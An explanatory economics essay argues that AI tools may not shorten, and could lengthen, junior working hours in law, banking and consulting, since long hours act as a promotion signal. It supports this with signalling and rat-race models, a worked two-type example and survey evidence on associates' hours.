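# Why AI productivity gains may lengthen working hours in law, banking and consulting

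## Long hours in law, banking and consulting, and the claim about AI

Corporate lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants are among the best-paid employees in rich countries and work some of the longest weeks. Law firms advise companies on contracts, lawsuits and takeovers. Investment banks arrange mergers and raise money for companies by selling shares and bonds, while consulting firms advise managers on strategy and organisation. Junior staff in all three industries spend much of their time on documents such as draft contracts, financial models and slide decks. Generative AI (software that writes text, code and analysis on request) now produces first versions of many of these in minutes, so one might expect junior staff to work shorter hours.

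AI may not shorten working hours in these professions, because senior people may use long hours to judge which juniors are committed enough to promote. If so, a junior who finishes a task in half the time has a motive to start another, because colleagues who want the same promotion will do so too. The time AI saves then goes into competing for promotion, and the working week stays the same length or gets longer.

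### The career ladder and the working week

A law graduate joins a large firm as an associate, a salaried lawyer who works under the partners. The partners own the firm and share its profits, and after roughly seven to ten years they decide which associates will become partners. Many firms have added a middle rank of salaried partners who own no share of the firm. Consulting firms have a similar structure. A recruit, whose title may be analyst, associate or consultant, goes on to manage projects and may then become a partner. The ranks in a bank run from analyst to associate to vice president and up to managing director, who is usually an employee with a large bonus. In banking, at least, hours fall with each promotion, according to Spelman College's *Investment banking hours* (2022), a careers guide for students, so a shorter week is part of the reward for moving up.

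Many of these firms have followed an up-or-out rule, under which junior professionals must be promoted within a set period or leave. Firms vary in how strictly they apply it. Where they enforce it, juniors cannot settle at a comfortable rank and work at a moderate pace.

Law firms have a further reason to count time. Most of them charge by the billable hour, an hour of work that a lawyer records and the firm charges to a client. Training, recruiting and office business do not count, so associates work more hours than their firms bill. *Update on Associate Hours Worked* (2016), published by NALP, a US association that collects employment data from law firms, put the average associate's year in 2014 at 2,081 hours worked and 1,806 billed, a difference of 275 hours. In the largest firms, the averages were 2,199 and 1,873. Firms also set targets for billable hours, which NALP (2014) reported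 as averaging 1,884 a year, and 1,918 at firms with more than 700 lawyers. These figures are a decade old.

A bank usually earns its fee when a deal closes rather than by the hour, yet its juniors work longer than the lawyers do. Bankers of all ranks who work on mergers and acquisitions reported an average of 67.3 hours a week for 2025, against 67.9 in 2024 and 67.1 in 2023, according to eFinancialCareers' *Where to find the best lifestyle*, which draws on the recruitment site's early 2026 poll of more than 2,700 finance professionals. The recruiting firm Odyssey Search Partners found that juniors at the largest banks averaged 81 hours a week in 2025, no less than in 2022, according to Briefly's *How Wall Street tries to keep junior hours in check*. In an informal poll in May 2024, about 200 junior bankers reported working about 80 hours a week and sleeping some five hours a night, according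 to Fortune's *Stressed out junior bankers have chest pains at the office* (2024).

All of these hours are self-reported, and they may be too high if the most exhausted people are the most likely to answer. Official time sheets can instead understate hours. JPMorgan capped its juniors' week at 80 hours in 2024, with an exemption for live deals, and other banks have limits too. *JPMorgan has started monitoring the keystrokes, video calls, and meetings* (Burleigh, 2026) recounts a 2024 Wall Street Journal finding that superiors at Bank of America routinely told juniors to lie about their hours to get round such limits.

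eFinancialCareers also reported a fall in hours among finance staff aged 20 to 25, from about 49 a week to about 40 in 2025, with smaller falls among older staff. But in eFinancialCareers' *The hardest-working bankers in the world are in French banks*, the average across finance rose by 2 per cent in the same year, to 45.9 hours. Both figures include compliance and technology staff as well as deal-makers, so neither is much guide to the hours of analysts working on takeovers. Good figures for consultants are harder to find.

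### Signals, prizes and productivity

A partner choosing whom to promote wants to know things that no file records, such as whether a junior will put clients first and keep going for decades. In economics, a signal is visible behaviour that others take as evidence of a hidden trait. Long hours are a signal when employers treat them as evidence of a trait such as commitment. The signal works only if long weeks are harder to bear for uncommitted juniors than for committed ones, because otherwise everyone would work them and the partner would learn nothing.

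Juniors behave as if their superiors are watching. Fortune described a banker who thought about seeing a doctor but held back, because everyone on his team was working the same hours and he did not want to stand out as the one who couldn't cope. His account is evidence of what one junior thought his superiors would notice, but it doesn't show whether superiors promote on hours.

The signal improves a worker's chance at the promotion prize, the gain that comes when a firm judges someone worth promoting or keeping. The prize may be a partnership, a bonus or simply the job. A salaried junior who stays until midnight earns nothing extra that month but is more likely to win the prize later. Suppose that a partnership is worth $3 million more over a career than the next-best job, and that 300 extra hours raise an associate's chance of getting it by two percentage points. Those hours are then worth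 $60,000 to the associate, or $200 each.

Few associates can be promoted, so promotion is a status competition, in which one person's gain in rank is another's loss. If every associate adds 300 hours, nobody's chances improve, but anyone who cut back alone would look less committed. Economists call this a rat-race equilibrium, a stable outcome in which everyone works longer than they would like.

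Even without signalling, economic theory does not settle whether higher productivity shortens the working day. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, describes a freelance programmer, paid by results, who used to work ten hours a day and can now achieve the same in two. The income effect reduces hours, because the programmer is richer and can afford more time off. The substitution effect increases them, because an afternoon off now means giving up five times as much income. Which effect is larger depends on how much the programmer values money against leisure, and on how long the high rate lasts once rivals have the same tools. For a law associate on a fixed salary, however, AI does not raise pay per hour, at least at first. It changes how much an hour of work adds to the associate's standing among colleagues.

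An employer can use a productivity gain in several ways. Total labour is headcount multiplied by hours per worker. Suppose a bank has 100 analysts who each work 80 hours a week, or 8,000 hours in all, and AI lets them do the same work in 6,000. The bank can keep all 100 and cut their week to 60 hours. It can keep 75 of them at 80 hours. Or it can keep everyone at 80 hours and get a third more work done. This third option is called absorption, meaning that the time saved by AI is filled with extra work rather than becoming free time or reducing staff. Many forecasts of job losses start from AI exposure, an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Exposure does not measure actual use or indicate which of the three options the bank will choose.

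### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The most famous prediction that technology will shorten work came from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He expected a temporary period of "technological unemployment", in which people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. In the longer run, he thought, people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. More recently, Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, has forecast a working week of three and a half days, according to the same Briefly summary that put junior bankers' working week at 81 hours.

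Keynes was essentially relying on the income effect. He argued that people have absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, and that a rich enough society can satisfy these and turn to other things. He recognised that the need to feel superior to others "may indeed be insatiable", since it rises with the general level, but he did not change his forecast. A contest for promotion comes close to what he had in mind, even if many contestants want the money or security more than the rank.

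For a long time, hours fell as he expected. In today's rich countries, the average worker put in between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and now works between 1,300 and 1,800, according to Our World in Data (2024). The fall is real, but these figures somewhat overstate it. The early ones cover only full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 onward cover all employees and the self-employed, according to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025). A junior banker's 81 hours a week over 48 weeks come to nearly 3,900 hours a year, more than the top of the nineteenth-century range.

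In the United States the working week then stopped shrinking. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, traces the average full-time week from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and not quite 39 in 1970. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980, though output per head had stayed on course for Keynes's eightfold rise. Friedman, a Harvard economist, attributes the halt mostly to inequality. Median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3 per cent a year after that, so the typical family never became as rich as Keynes expected and had less reason to take time off.

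That may well account for the typical family, but not for well-paid professionals, who grew richer and worked more. Kuhn and Lozano (2008), in *The Expanding Workweek?*, used US survey data from 1979 to 2006 to show that employed men had become more likely to work over 48 hours a week. The increase was greatest in the 1980s and among men who were highly educated, highly paid, older or salaried. By 2002 the best-paid fifth were twice as likely to work long hours as the worst-paid fifth, according to NBER's *Why High Earners Work Longer Hours*, a summary of an earlier version of the same research. The data cover only men and end well before generative AI, but they describe the group that lawyers, bankers and consultants belong to, and decades of better office technology did not shorten that group's workweek.

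### What AI tools now do in these jobs

By late 2026 AI had reached everyday work in all three professions. The International Legal Technology Association surveyed more than 500 of its member firms, and 94 per cent said they were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists the main uses as first drafts of documents, meeting notes, legal research, and the summary or analysis of long files, each at 73 to 79 per cent. However, the 94 per cent figure includes firms that were only exploring AI, and only two AI products were fully deployed among lawyers in at least half of the firms. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft added a legal version of its Copilot assistant, which covers contract review, drafting and tracking contractual obligations.

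According to Davies in *Morning Coffee*, a daily column on banking, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo use Rogo, a start-up's tool for financial modelling and deal work, and Citi rolled it out in November. One investment bank's chief executive told Adams (2026) that such tools could do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately (*Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*).

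The consulting firm McKinsey went from 3,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to about 20,000 in eighteen months, alongside 40,000 staff, Angelo (2026) reported in January in *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools*. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that, according to McKinsey's leadership, AI saved 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in one year. That averages under 38 hours per employee, less than one working week a year. Juniors presumably saved more, since they do most of the searching.

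### The claim in four links

The argument that AI may lengthen hours, or at least fail to shorten them, is a chain:

1. Hours signal commitment, and firms promote, reward or keep juniors partly on the strength of them.
2. AI raises the output of an hour's work.
3. The contest for promotion absorbs the gain: juniors put the saved time into more work because their rivals do.
4. Hours per worker therefore hold steady or rise.

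Any of these can be wrong, and each needs its own test. Long weeks may come from the work itself. Work on a takeover often continues through the weekend, and the client wants the person who already knows the file. The economist Claudia Goldin, whom Harford cites, calls jobs like those in corporate law and investment banking "greedy jobs" because they pay disproportionately well for long hours and constant availability. A firm could pay for availability without drawing any conclusion about an employee's character. For the signalling account to hold, firms must also reward hours beyond what the work or the client requires.

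Output per hour may also rise by less than expected from the tools, since somebody has to check their work and drafting is only part of the job. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, summarises an essay by Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor that divides a consultant's value into analysis, judgement, coordination, credibility and accountability. AI is already very good at analysis, but much of the fee pays for the other four. These include persuading a divisional head to accept a budget cut and giving a board enough confidence to sign, and making slides faster does little to speed up either.

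The time AI saves may not be absorbed by more work if firms use the gain to cut headcount. The bank chief who praised the new tools to Adams concluded that banks need fewer analysts. Adams would rather they hired more, reasoning that if each analyst produces twice as much, it is worth hiring twice as many. According to Davies, graduate hiring has not fallen across the industry so far. A happier possibility is that AI makes the quality of a junior's work easier to see, and partners stop caring who is still at a desk at midnight.

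Hours may also hold steady for reasons unrelated to promotion. Brianne Sterling, who heads investment banking at the recruiter Selby Jennings, said that juniors' hours had not changed meaningfully but that they were working on more live deals, Briefly reported. If extra work were absorbing the time AI saves, juniors would handle more deals in the same 81 hours. The same could happen in a busy year without AI, and investment banking revenue did rise in 2025.

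## How long hours come to serve as a signal

### Spence's signals and Akerlof's production line

An employer usually learns how good a worker is only after some time in the job. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, therefore described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, much like buying a lottery ticket. Among the things an employer can see about applicants, he distinguished indices, such as age or sex, which applicants cannot change, from signals, which they can change by spending money, time or effort. His main example of a signal was education. Hours of work also fit the definition, and he named promotion as one setting where the theory might apply.

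The condition that a signal must be harder for the wrong people to send comes from Spence, who counted time and strain as costs as well as money. In his example, a Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker 0.5, and it makes neither more productive. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units belongs to Group II, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A Group I worker who studied that long would keep only 0.5 after the cost, less than the 1 available without studying. A Group II worker would keep 1.25, and so studies. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change the belief.

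Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the groups equally well, but a higher one costs Group II more. If the two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off with no signal. An employer who could not tell the groups apart would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, Group I gets 1, and Group II gets less than 1.5 after the cost of its education. But a Group II worker cannot gain by giving up education alone, because the employer would take that worker for a member of Group I. When Group II is a minority, it can be better off with the signal, because the average wage it would otherwise get is low.

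Spence also described a market in which the signal carries no information. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with less education than some threshold is a Group I worker, and treats everyone else as average. If the threshold is low enough, everybody studies up to it. The employer learns nothing from this, but a worker who studied less would be paid less. A job can therefore have a stable entry requirement that serves no purpose.

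Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) applied similar reasoning to the pace of work. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010) summarises his example of a production line whose workers share a reward for their total output. Some are inclined to work hard and others are not, and the employer cannot tell them apart. If both kinds join the same line and earn the same wage, the hard workers in effect subsidise the others. A firm can prevent this by running the line uncomfortably fast. The speed is unpleasant for the hard workers but worse for the others, who stay away.

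Firms that want hard workers would all be more profitable if they slowed down together. But a firm that slowed down alone would attract everyone who had been avoiding the faster firms. Rebitzer and Taylor add that the fast pace might persist even if few workers were avoiding it, because the one slower firm would get them all.

In Spence's model, workers choose how much to signal, while in Akerlof's the firm sets the speed of work and workers decide whether to join. Kurlat and Scheuer note that economists have traditionally called such problems signalling or screening depending on which side proposes the terms. Junior professionals face a mixture of the two, since their firms set targets for hours and they decide how far to exceed them.

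### A model with two kinds of junior

A small model can show how the same logic lengthens a working week. It is an illustration with hypothetical numbers, not an estimate for any firm. A junior who works *h* hours a week gets

a·h + W − k·h²/2

*a* is the value of an hour's work to the junior, in pay, bonus or experience. *W* is the promotion prize, which the junior gets only if the partner judges them to be committed. The last term is the burden of the work, which rises with the square of the hours, so each extra hour is harder to bear than the one before. The number *k* sets how heavy the burden is. It is 1 for less committed juniors and 0.8 for committed ones. In this example, *a* is 40 and *W* is 200, so the prize is worth as much as five hours of work each week.

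Suppose first that the partner ignores hours when choosing whom to promote. Each junior then adds hours until the benefit of another hour, *a*, equals its burden, *k·h*, and so works *a/k* hours. The less committed junior works 40 hours and the committed one works 50. The prize does not affect either choice, because extra hours cannot win it.

Now suppose that the partner wants to use hours to give the prize only to committed juniors. Committed juniors would choose to work 50 hours anyway, but if the prize went to anyone who worked 50 hours, less committed juniors would work 50 hours too. They would lose 50 by working the extra ten hours but gain a prize of 200. The table shows what each kind of junior gets from weeks of different lengths.

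| Hours a week | Less committed, without the prize | Less committed, with the prize | Committed, without the prize | Committed, with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 750 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 600 | 800 | 960 | 1,160 |
| 70 | 350 | 550 | 840 | 1,040 |

The partner therefore needs a week so long that imitation does not pay. For a junior who would prefer *a/k* hours, working *h* hours instead costs (k/2)·(h − a/k)². Imitation stops paying when this cost equals the prize, *W*. Solving for *h* gives

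h = a/k + √(2W/k)

With *k* = 1 for the less committed, this comes to 40 + √400, or 60 hours. At 60 hours a less committed junior with the prize gets 800, the same as from a 40-hour week without it, and so gains nothing by working the extra hours. Committed juniors work 60 hours instead of the 50 they would prefer. The extra ten hours leave them 40 worse off before counting the prize, which is worth 200.

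This is a rat-race equilibrium. A committed junior who alone went back to 50 hours would save 40 and lose the 200. Cutting back by a single hour, to 59, would save less than 8 and still lose the 200, because the partner would no longer be sure that the junior was committed. Less committed juniors are already working the week they like best. The partner cannot relax the standard to 55 hours either, because a less committed junior would then give up only 112.5 to gain 200. Both kinds would work 55 hours, and the partner could not tell them apart.

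In this model, the more committed juniors overwork. They like the job and would happily do 50 hours a week, but they work longer than that to win the prize. The less committed give up the prize and work exactly as long as they want to, so the complaints about hours come from juniors who like the work.

The share of less committed juniors does not affect the result. Even if only one junior in a hundred were less committed, the partner would still need a 60-hour week to identify that one, and the other 99 would work ten hours more than they want to. In Spence's example, too, the sizes of the two groups had no effect on the threshold.

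Sixty hours is the shortest week that works as a signal. Committed juniors would work up to about 72 hours rather than lose the prize, so a firm could also settle on 65 or 70, though the partner would learn nothing more from the longer week. Two firms that do the same work could therefore have quite different hours because they started with different expectations.

A long-hours norm can also persist when partners learn nothing from it, as in Spence's market with the useless entry requirement. Suppose that half of the juniors are committed, everyone works 54 hours, and the partner picks half at random for the prize. A place in this draw is worth 100 on average, and a less committed junior values avoiding the extra hours at 98, so everyone keeps to the norm as long as the partner rules out anyone who works less. Similar hours across a whole intake are therefore not enough to show that partners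 learn anything about the juniors from their hours.

The model depends on *k* being lower for the people the firm wants. In practice, some of the things that make long hours hard to bear have little to do with attachment to the job. An excellent junior lawyer with a small child may have a higher *k* than a colleague with poor judgement and few ties outside the office. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that overwork in the professions is most intense in the years when people usually start families. A partner who treats long hours as evidence of commitment is therefore also, to some extent, selecting people who have nobody to look after.

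In the model, everyone the partner judges committed gets the prize, whereas a real firm may have several candidates for each partnership. A limit on places would probably make the rat race worse, because committed juniors would then have to outwork each other as well as the less committed. But even without a limit, the model produces a rat race if employers cannot see commitment directly and juniors value the reward for it.

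### Why partners want hard-working successors

In Spence's model, employers want to identify productive workers because they are worth more. A law firm also has a reason to identify the lawyers who mind long hours least, even if all its lawyers are equally good at law. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) traces that reason to the way partners share income.

In their model, a young lawyer spends one period as a salaried associate and may then become a partner with an equal share of the firm's profits. There are two types of lawyer, who are equally productive per hour but differ in how many hours they like to work. Equal sharing gives partners a motive to free-ride on each other's work. In a firm with 100 equal partners, one who stays late and earns the firm another $10,000 keeps only $100 of it, so money alone gives a partner little reason to stay late. A partner who likes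 long hours will stay late anyway, and the others will benefit, so partners have a strong reason to admit only people who like long hours.

The same motive affects partners who are about to leave. Barlevy and Neal (2017) explain in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* that retiring partners in this model sell their shares to the next generation through bidding. Hard-working lawyers make the firm more profitable and so can pay more for a share. Retiring partners therefore have a financial interest in who succeeds them, even though they will have left the firm.

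Partners can judge whether associates like working long hours from what they have done over several years, but not by asking them, since everyone who wants a partnership would say yes. A lawyer who prefers short hours finds it too hard to keep up the pretence for that long, so a record of long hours is credible evidence about the future. As in the two-type model, associates work longer than would be efficient. Barlevy and Neal note that once associates become partners, they work less than would be efficient, because they share the proceeds of each extra hour.

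In this model, long hours signal that a lawyer is willing to work such hours again. They do not signal talent, since both types of lawyer are equally able. It is much less clear that long hours are evidence of good legal work, and partners may well confuse willingness to work long hours with the quality of the work.

The model explains long hours but not up-or-out rules. Barlevy and Neal observe that in its equilibrium every associate becomes a partner and nobody changes firm or leaves the profession. Lawyers who want shorter hours start at firms that offer them, so no firm has to turn anyone away. Barlevy and Neal propose their own explanation for both long hours and up-or-out rules, in which heavy workloads reveal associates' ability rather than their willingness to work long hours.

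Many partnerships also no longer share profits equally. According to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*, partners' pay reflects their experience, expertise and success in winning clients. A partner who keeps more of what they bring in has less reason to free-ride, and the other partners lose less when a colleague goes home early. Most investment banks are no longer partnerships, as Barlevy and Neal note. Their managing directors may still want to promote people who will work hard, but profit-sharing does not explain why.

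### What the two law firms' partners and associates said

Landers and colleagues tested the model by asking partners and associates at two large law firms on the US East Coast what mattered in promotion decisions. *Rat Race* (Bleakley, 1997), an account from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that the partners ranked the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. Taken alone, this ranking looks like weak support for the theory, since hours came behind quality.

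Quality is hard for a partnership to judge, however. Each partner has worked closely with only some of the associates, and groups within a firm campaign for their favourites. Bleakley writes that partners therefore look for an objective measure, and hours are one of the few available. About a third of the partners surveyed regarded hours as a very important indicator of quality. Though a minority, these partners were using hours, which they could see, to infer quality, which they could not, as the signalling theory requires. Rebitzer and Taylor, who later summarised the survey, report that partners also judged an associate's motivation to excel by willingness to work long hours.

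This evidence is stronger than the fact that firms promote associates with high billable hours. Billable hours bring in revenue, and a partner could reward them for that reason alone. The answers suggest that at least some partners also took hours as evidence about the associate.

Associates gave hours more weight than the partners did. They considered hours the most important factor in promotion and an important sign of quality. They may simply have been wrong, but Spence's account of beliefs suggests how such a mistake could last. An employer's belief about a signal survives as long as nothing contradicts it, and choices that nobody makes produce no evidence. Associates' beliefs may survive for the same reason. If no associate dares to bill far fewer hours than the rest, nobody finds out whether the partners would have promoted one who did.

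Landers and colleagues also asked associates about their own preferences. Most would have liked to work shorter hours for a correspondingly lower salary, but their willingness to do so depended on how many hours the other associates worked.

In an ordinary job, people who would rather have more free time and less money should want that whatever their colleagues do. In a rat race, their preference should depend on what their colleagues do. In the two-type model, a 60-hour week with the prize is worth 1,160 to a committed junior. A 50-hour week is worth 1,000 if the junior cuts back alone, and 1,200 if everyone cuts back and the committed still get the prize. The junior would therefore refuse to cut back alone but welcome a cut for everyone, much as the associates said they would. Other explanations would fit too. Some associates may have felt it unfair to leave work to colleagues, and others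 may have needed to be in the office when the rest of the team was there.

Other surveys make the first finding, that associates would trade pay for time, look fairly solid. Shank (1986) reported US employees' answers to a similar question in an official household survey in May 1985. Most wanted to keep their hours, about a quarter wanted more hours and more money, and only 8 per cent would have worked less for proportionately less pay. Associates at the two firms were therefore unusual in that a majority wanted to cut back. Part of the difference may be that associates are well paid and can better afford the time off, an explanation that does not depend on signalling.

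Later polls of associates point the same way. *Associates in the Trenches* reported a 2007 survey by the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, in which 84.2 per cent of 2,377 associates said they would accept lower pay for a lower billable-hour requirement. Among those who wanted a 20 per cent cut in hours, 15.1 per cent would have given up 25 or 30 per cent of their pay to get it. The magazine called the survey unscientific. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reported a 2024 survey of more than 500 Generation Z associates by the legal recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa, in which over half said they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours. Neither poll tested whether associates' answers depended on what other associates did, which would distinguish a rat race from ordinary overwork.

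Some comments from inside the profession are close to the theory. Carl Leonard, a former chairman of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, told ABA Journal that associates who want to cut back are unwilling to accept the real trade-off, "being a kind of so so lawyer". If partners generally think this way, asking for shorter hours is a bad signal in itself. Leonard may have meant only that lawyers who work less also learn less. In the same article, Paul Irving, chairman of the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, acknowledged that many talented lawyers want to work fewer hours and said that some at his firm did so. If he was right, hours are an unreliable guide to talent. Darwin Conner, a chief diversity officer at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told the legal news site Above the Law that associates feel they are competing and want to "send everybody the message that you work hard and should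 be valued".

The survey by Landers and colleagues remains the most direct test of the signalling account in a law firm, but it covered only two large firms in one region, which cannot represent the profession, let alone banks and consultancies. The answers probably date from the early 1990s, since *Rat race redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1993) is an earlier version of the paper. They are also stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose without having to act on it. Associates who wanted shorter hours could have moved to small or mid-sized firms, where lawyers typically work 42 to 54 hours a week, according to figures from the legal software company Clio quoted by WorkLife. But moving would also have meant giving up the chance of a partnership at the larger firm, so staying does not prove that their stated preference was insincere.

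Rebitzer and Taylor describe a study of a wider group of workers by the economist Gicheva, who followed people who had taken the GMAT, the entrance test for business schools. Among those who worked 48 hours a week or more when they were young, the ones who worked longest had faster wage growth later. Below 48 hours there was no such relationship. This is roughly what one would expect if employers ignored ordinary differences in hours and rewarded only exceptional ones. It could also mean that people who work very long weeks learn more, or that ambitious people both work longer and earn more, whatever employers infer from their hours.

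Rebitzer and Taylor also point out that a junior's signal can influence other employers. If a lawyer spent six years at a firm known for gruelling hours, the next employer can infer something about them even if they never made partner. The reward for long hours can include a good job elsewhere, so associates who doubt that they will become partners still have a reason to keep up their hours.

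## Other reasons these professions work long hours

Besides signalling, economists have offered four explanations for long hours in these professions. Juniors may overwork to build a reputation when neither they nor their employers yet know how able they are. Firms may give juniors heavy workloads to find out who could be a partner. Some people may mind working long hours less than others and choose careers that reward it. Or clients may need one adviser who is always available, and pay more for that.

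### Overwork when nobody knows who is able

In the signalling model, juniors know how much they mind long hours, but partners do not know this. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) instead assumes that workers know no more about their own ability than employers do, and that both learn about it from what the worker produces. Firms cannot write contracts that pay for output, so they set pay in advance according to reputation. A worker who puts in extra effort that the firm cannot see produces more, seems more able and earns more later. Economists call this incentive to work harder "career concerns".

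Suppose a junior's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and partners attribute half of any difference between actual and expected output to ability and half to luck. If they expect 10 units of effort and a junior secretly puts in 12, output is two units higher than expected, and they raise their estimate of that junior's ability by one unit. But every junior has the same incentive, so partners come to expect 12. Putting in 12 then improves nobody's reputation, but a junior who went back to 10 would seem one unit less able.

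As in a rat race, nobody gains by cutting back alone. But Barlevy and Neal note that effort in career-concerns models need not be excessive. Without career concerns, a worker whose pay is already fixed would have little reason to try, so these concerns may only raise effort toward the efficient level. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected errors in Holmström's mathematics without qualitatively changing his results.

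Career concerns give juniors a reason to hide long hours, while signalling commitment gives them a reason to show them, for example by sending an email on Sunday night. In Holmström's model, extra effort helps a junior because partners do not see it. If they knew that a good memo had taken 80 hours, they would allow for the time and think the junior less able. Under signalling, the 80 hours help only if partners see them. Law firms record hours, which leaves less room for hidden effort, though an associate can still leave some off the time sheet to look faster.

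Barlevy and Neal also assume that nobody knows a recruit's ability at the start, but in their model effort is not hidden. Recruits audition as associates for one period, then become partners, stay on as experienced associates or leave the profession. Only those of high ability can be partners, because anyone else in the job would cause enormous losses. The more tasks associates do, the more likely the results are to reveal their ability.

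A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a low-ability associate produces 1 unit per task and a high-ability one produces 1.5, and luck raises or lowers the total by up to 20 units, with every amount equally likely. After 20 tasks, the low-ability associate has produced between 0 and 40 units and the high-ability one between 10 and 50. The firm can be certain which type an associate is only if the total is below 10 or above 40, and the chance of that is 25 per cent. After 40 tasks, the ranges are 20 to 60 and 40 to 80, and the chance of being certain rises to 50 per cent.

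The best workload for an associate is therefore heavier than the output alone would justify, because the last few tasks also help the firm to find partners. The long hours are efficient in this model. A planner who wanted the best outcome for everyone would choose the same workload, and so would associates who paid for their own office and staff and kept what they earned.

When partners become more productive, firms gain more from finding associates who could be partners, so associates should do more tasks. When experienced lawyers who are not partners become more productive, the workload should stay the same or fall, because a firm loses less if it never learns whether an associate could be a partner.

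The same comparison determines whether a firm should have an up-or-out rule. A competent associate who stays on fills a position the firm could use to try out a newcomer. If partners are valuable enough, the firm does better with the newcomer. Associates also prefer to leave once they know they will not become partners, since the chance of partnership was what made the hours worth working. In Landers and colleagues' model, every associate becomes a partner, so an up-or-out rule would never apply.

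Barlevy and Neal use their model to explain why large companies ask less of their graduate recruits. A large company has many useful senior jobs below the top, so it has no urgent need to find out whether a recruit suits one particular post. Law and accounting firms became somewhat more like large companies when they created permanent senior jobs for specialists, and the accounting firms also offered more holidays and flexible schedules. The model fits this history, but mergers and new information technology were changing these firms at the same time, and Barlevy and Neal found no data to separate the causes.

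An audition can also explain why associates say they would accept less pay for shorter hours. They may be assuming that their chances of promotion would stay the same, which no firm can guarantee. Associates' willingness to cut back also depended on what their colleagues did. Barlevy and Neal suggest that hearing about colleagues' hours may simply have reminded associates that promotion depends on effort. That is possible, but in Barlevy and Neal's model a colleague's hours have no effect on an associate's prospects, so a contest explains the answers more directly.

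### People who mind long hours less, and clients who want one person

Hours could also differ because workers differ in how quickly they learn and how much they value leisure. *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market* (Gicheva, 2013) presents a model in which employers can see both traits, so workers don't need to signal them. In the model, longer hours build skill, and senior jobs reward skill more than junior ones do. People who learn fast or don't much mind long hours choose jobs with a career ladder and work longer from the start. If the pay gap between senior and junior jobs widens, more people choose these jobs and everyone in them works longer.

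Gicheva tested the model with the survey of business-school test-takers. Among 1,911 people whose wages grew by about 6 per cent a year on average, each additional five hours worked per week above about 47 was associated with roughly one percentage point more wage growth a year. The relationship was almost the same for people who changed employer as for those who stayed. A promotion contest inside one firm cannot explain the gains of people who left it, unless their next employer also took long hours into account.

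In a second survey, which had followed a group of Americans since 1979, Gicheva found that hours beyond 46 a week had no relationship with later wage growth among self-employed men. If long weeks paid off only because people learned more, they should have paid off for these men too. The reward for very long weeks therefore seems to depend on having an employer, as it would if employers ran career ladders or judged workers by their hours.

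Goldin's 2014 explanation of "greedy jobs", as Barlevy and Neal summarise it, is that long hours can pay so well because some jobs require constant communication with clients and colleagues. Suppose two lawyers share a takeover, each working 30 hours a week and spending five of those hours briefing the other. The client gets 50 useful hours a week, against 60 from one lawyer who does all the work. An hour from the lawyer who works 60 is therefore worth more, and the firm can pay more for it.

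Goldin compared occupations using a 2010 US census survey and found that the gap between men's and women's earnings was largest where pay rose most steeply with long hours. That fits her argument that inflexible jobs penalise people with children, but it does not show why the jobs pay this way, because a rat race would also reward the longest hours and penalise parents.

Barlevy and Neal note that neither Gicheva nor Goldin explains up-or-out rules. If clients' need for continuity sets a lawyer's hours, those hours should stay long while the lawyer serves the same kind of client, whether or not a promotion is at stake.

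### What lawyers do when the contest ends

Barlevy and Neal used surveys of US law firms from 2007 to 2014 to study whether lawyers work less when promotion is no longer at stake. Among lawyers with eight to twelve years' experience, they compared associates with counsel, a senior post that rarely leads to partnership. Counsel billed an average of 1,128 hours a year, 24 per cent fewer than the 1,493 billed by associates. Firms charged more for counsel's time, $304 an hour against $259, and the two groups earned almost the same, about $144,000. The pattern was similar among men alone, so mothers choosing a slower career do not account for it.

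These surveys did not follow individuals, and they counted only billed hours. Another survey, *After the JD*, interviewed the same lawyers in 2002 and 2012. Barlevy and Neal studied those who were associates in 2002. Lawyers who later left the partnership track cut their working week by 3.7 hours relative to those who stayed on it. For men who had started at firms with more than 150 lawyers, the difference was 7.4 hours. Lawyers who were still associates in 2012 worked 2.4 hours a week more than they had ten years earlier, while those who had left private firms or worked for themselves worked 2.9 hours less. Annual earnings rose by about 45 per cent in both groups, so hourly earnings rose more in the second group.

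In 2002 the future leavers were working 49.9 hours a week and the future partners 51.7. That small difference is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply differ in how much they like to work, though tastes can change, and many people have children in their thirties. Goldin's account also has some trouble explaining the counsel, whose clients paid high rates even though they billed far fewer hours. Continuity was therefore not essential to all expensive legal work, though counsel may get specialist questions that need less of it.

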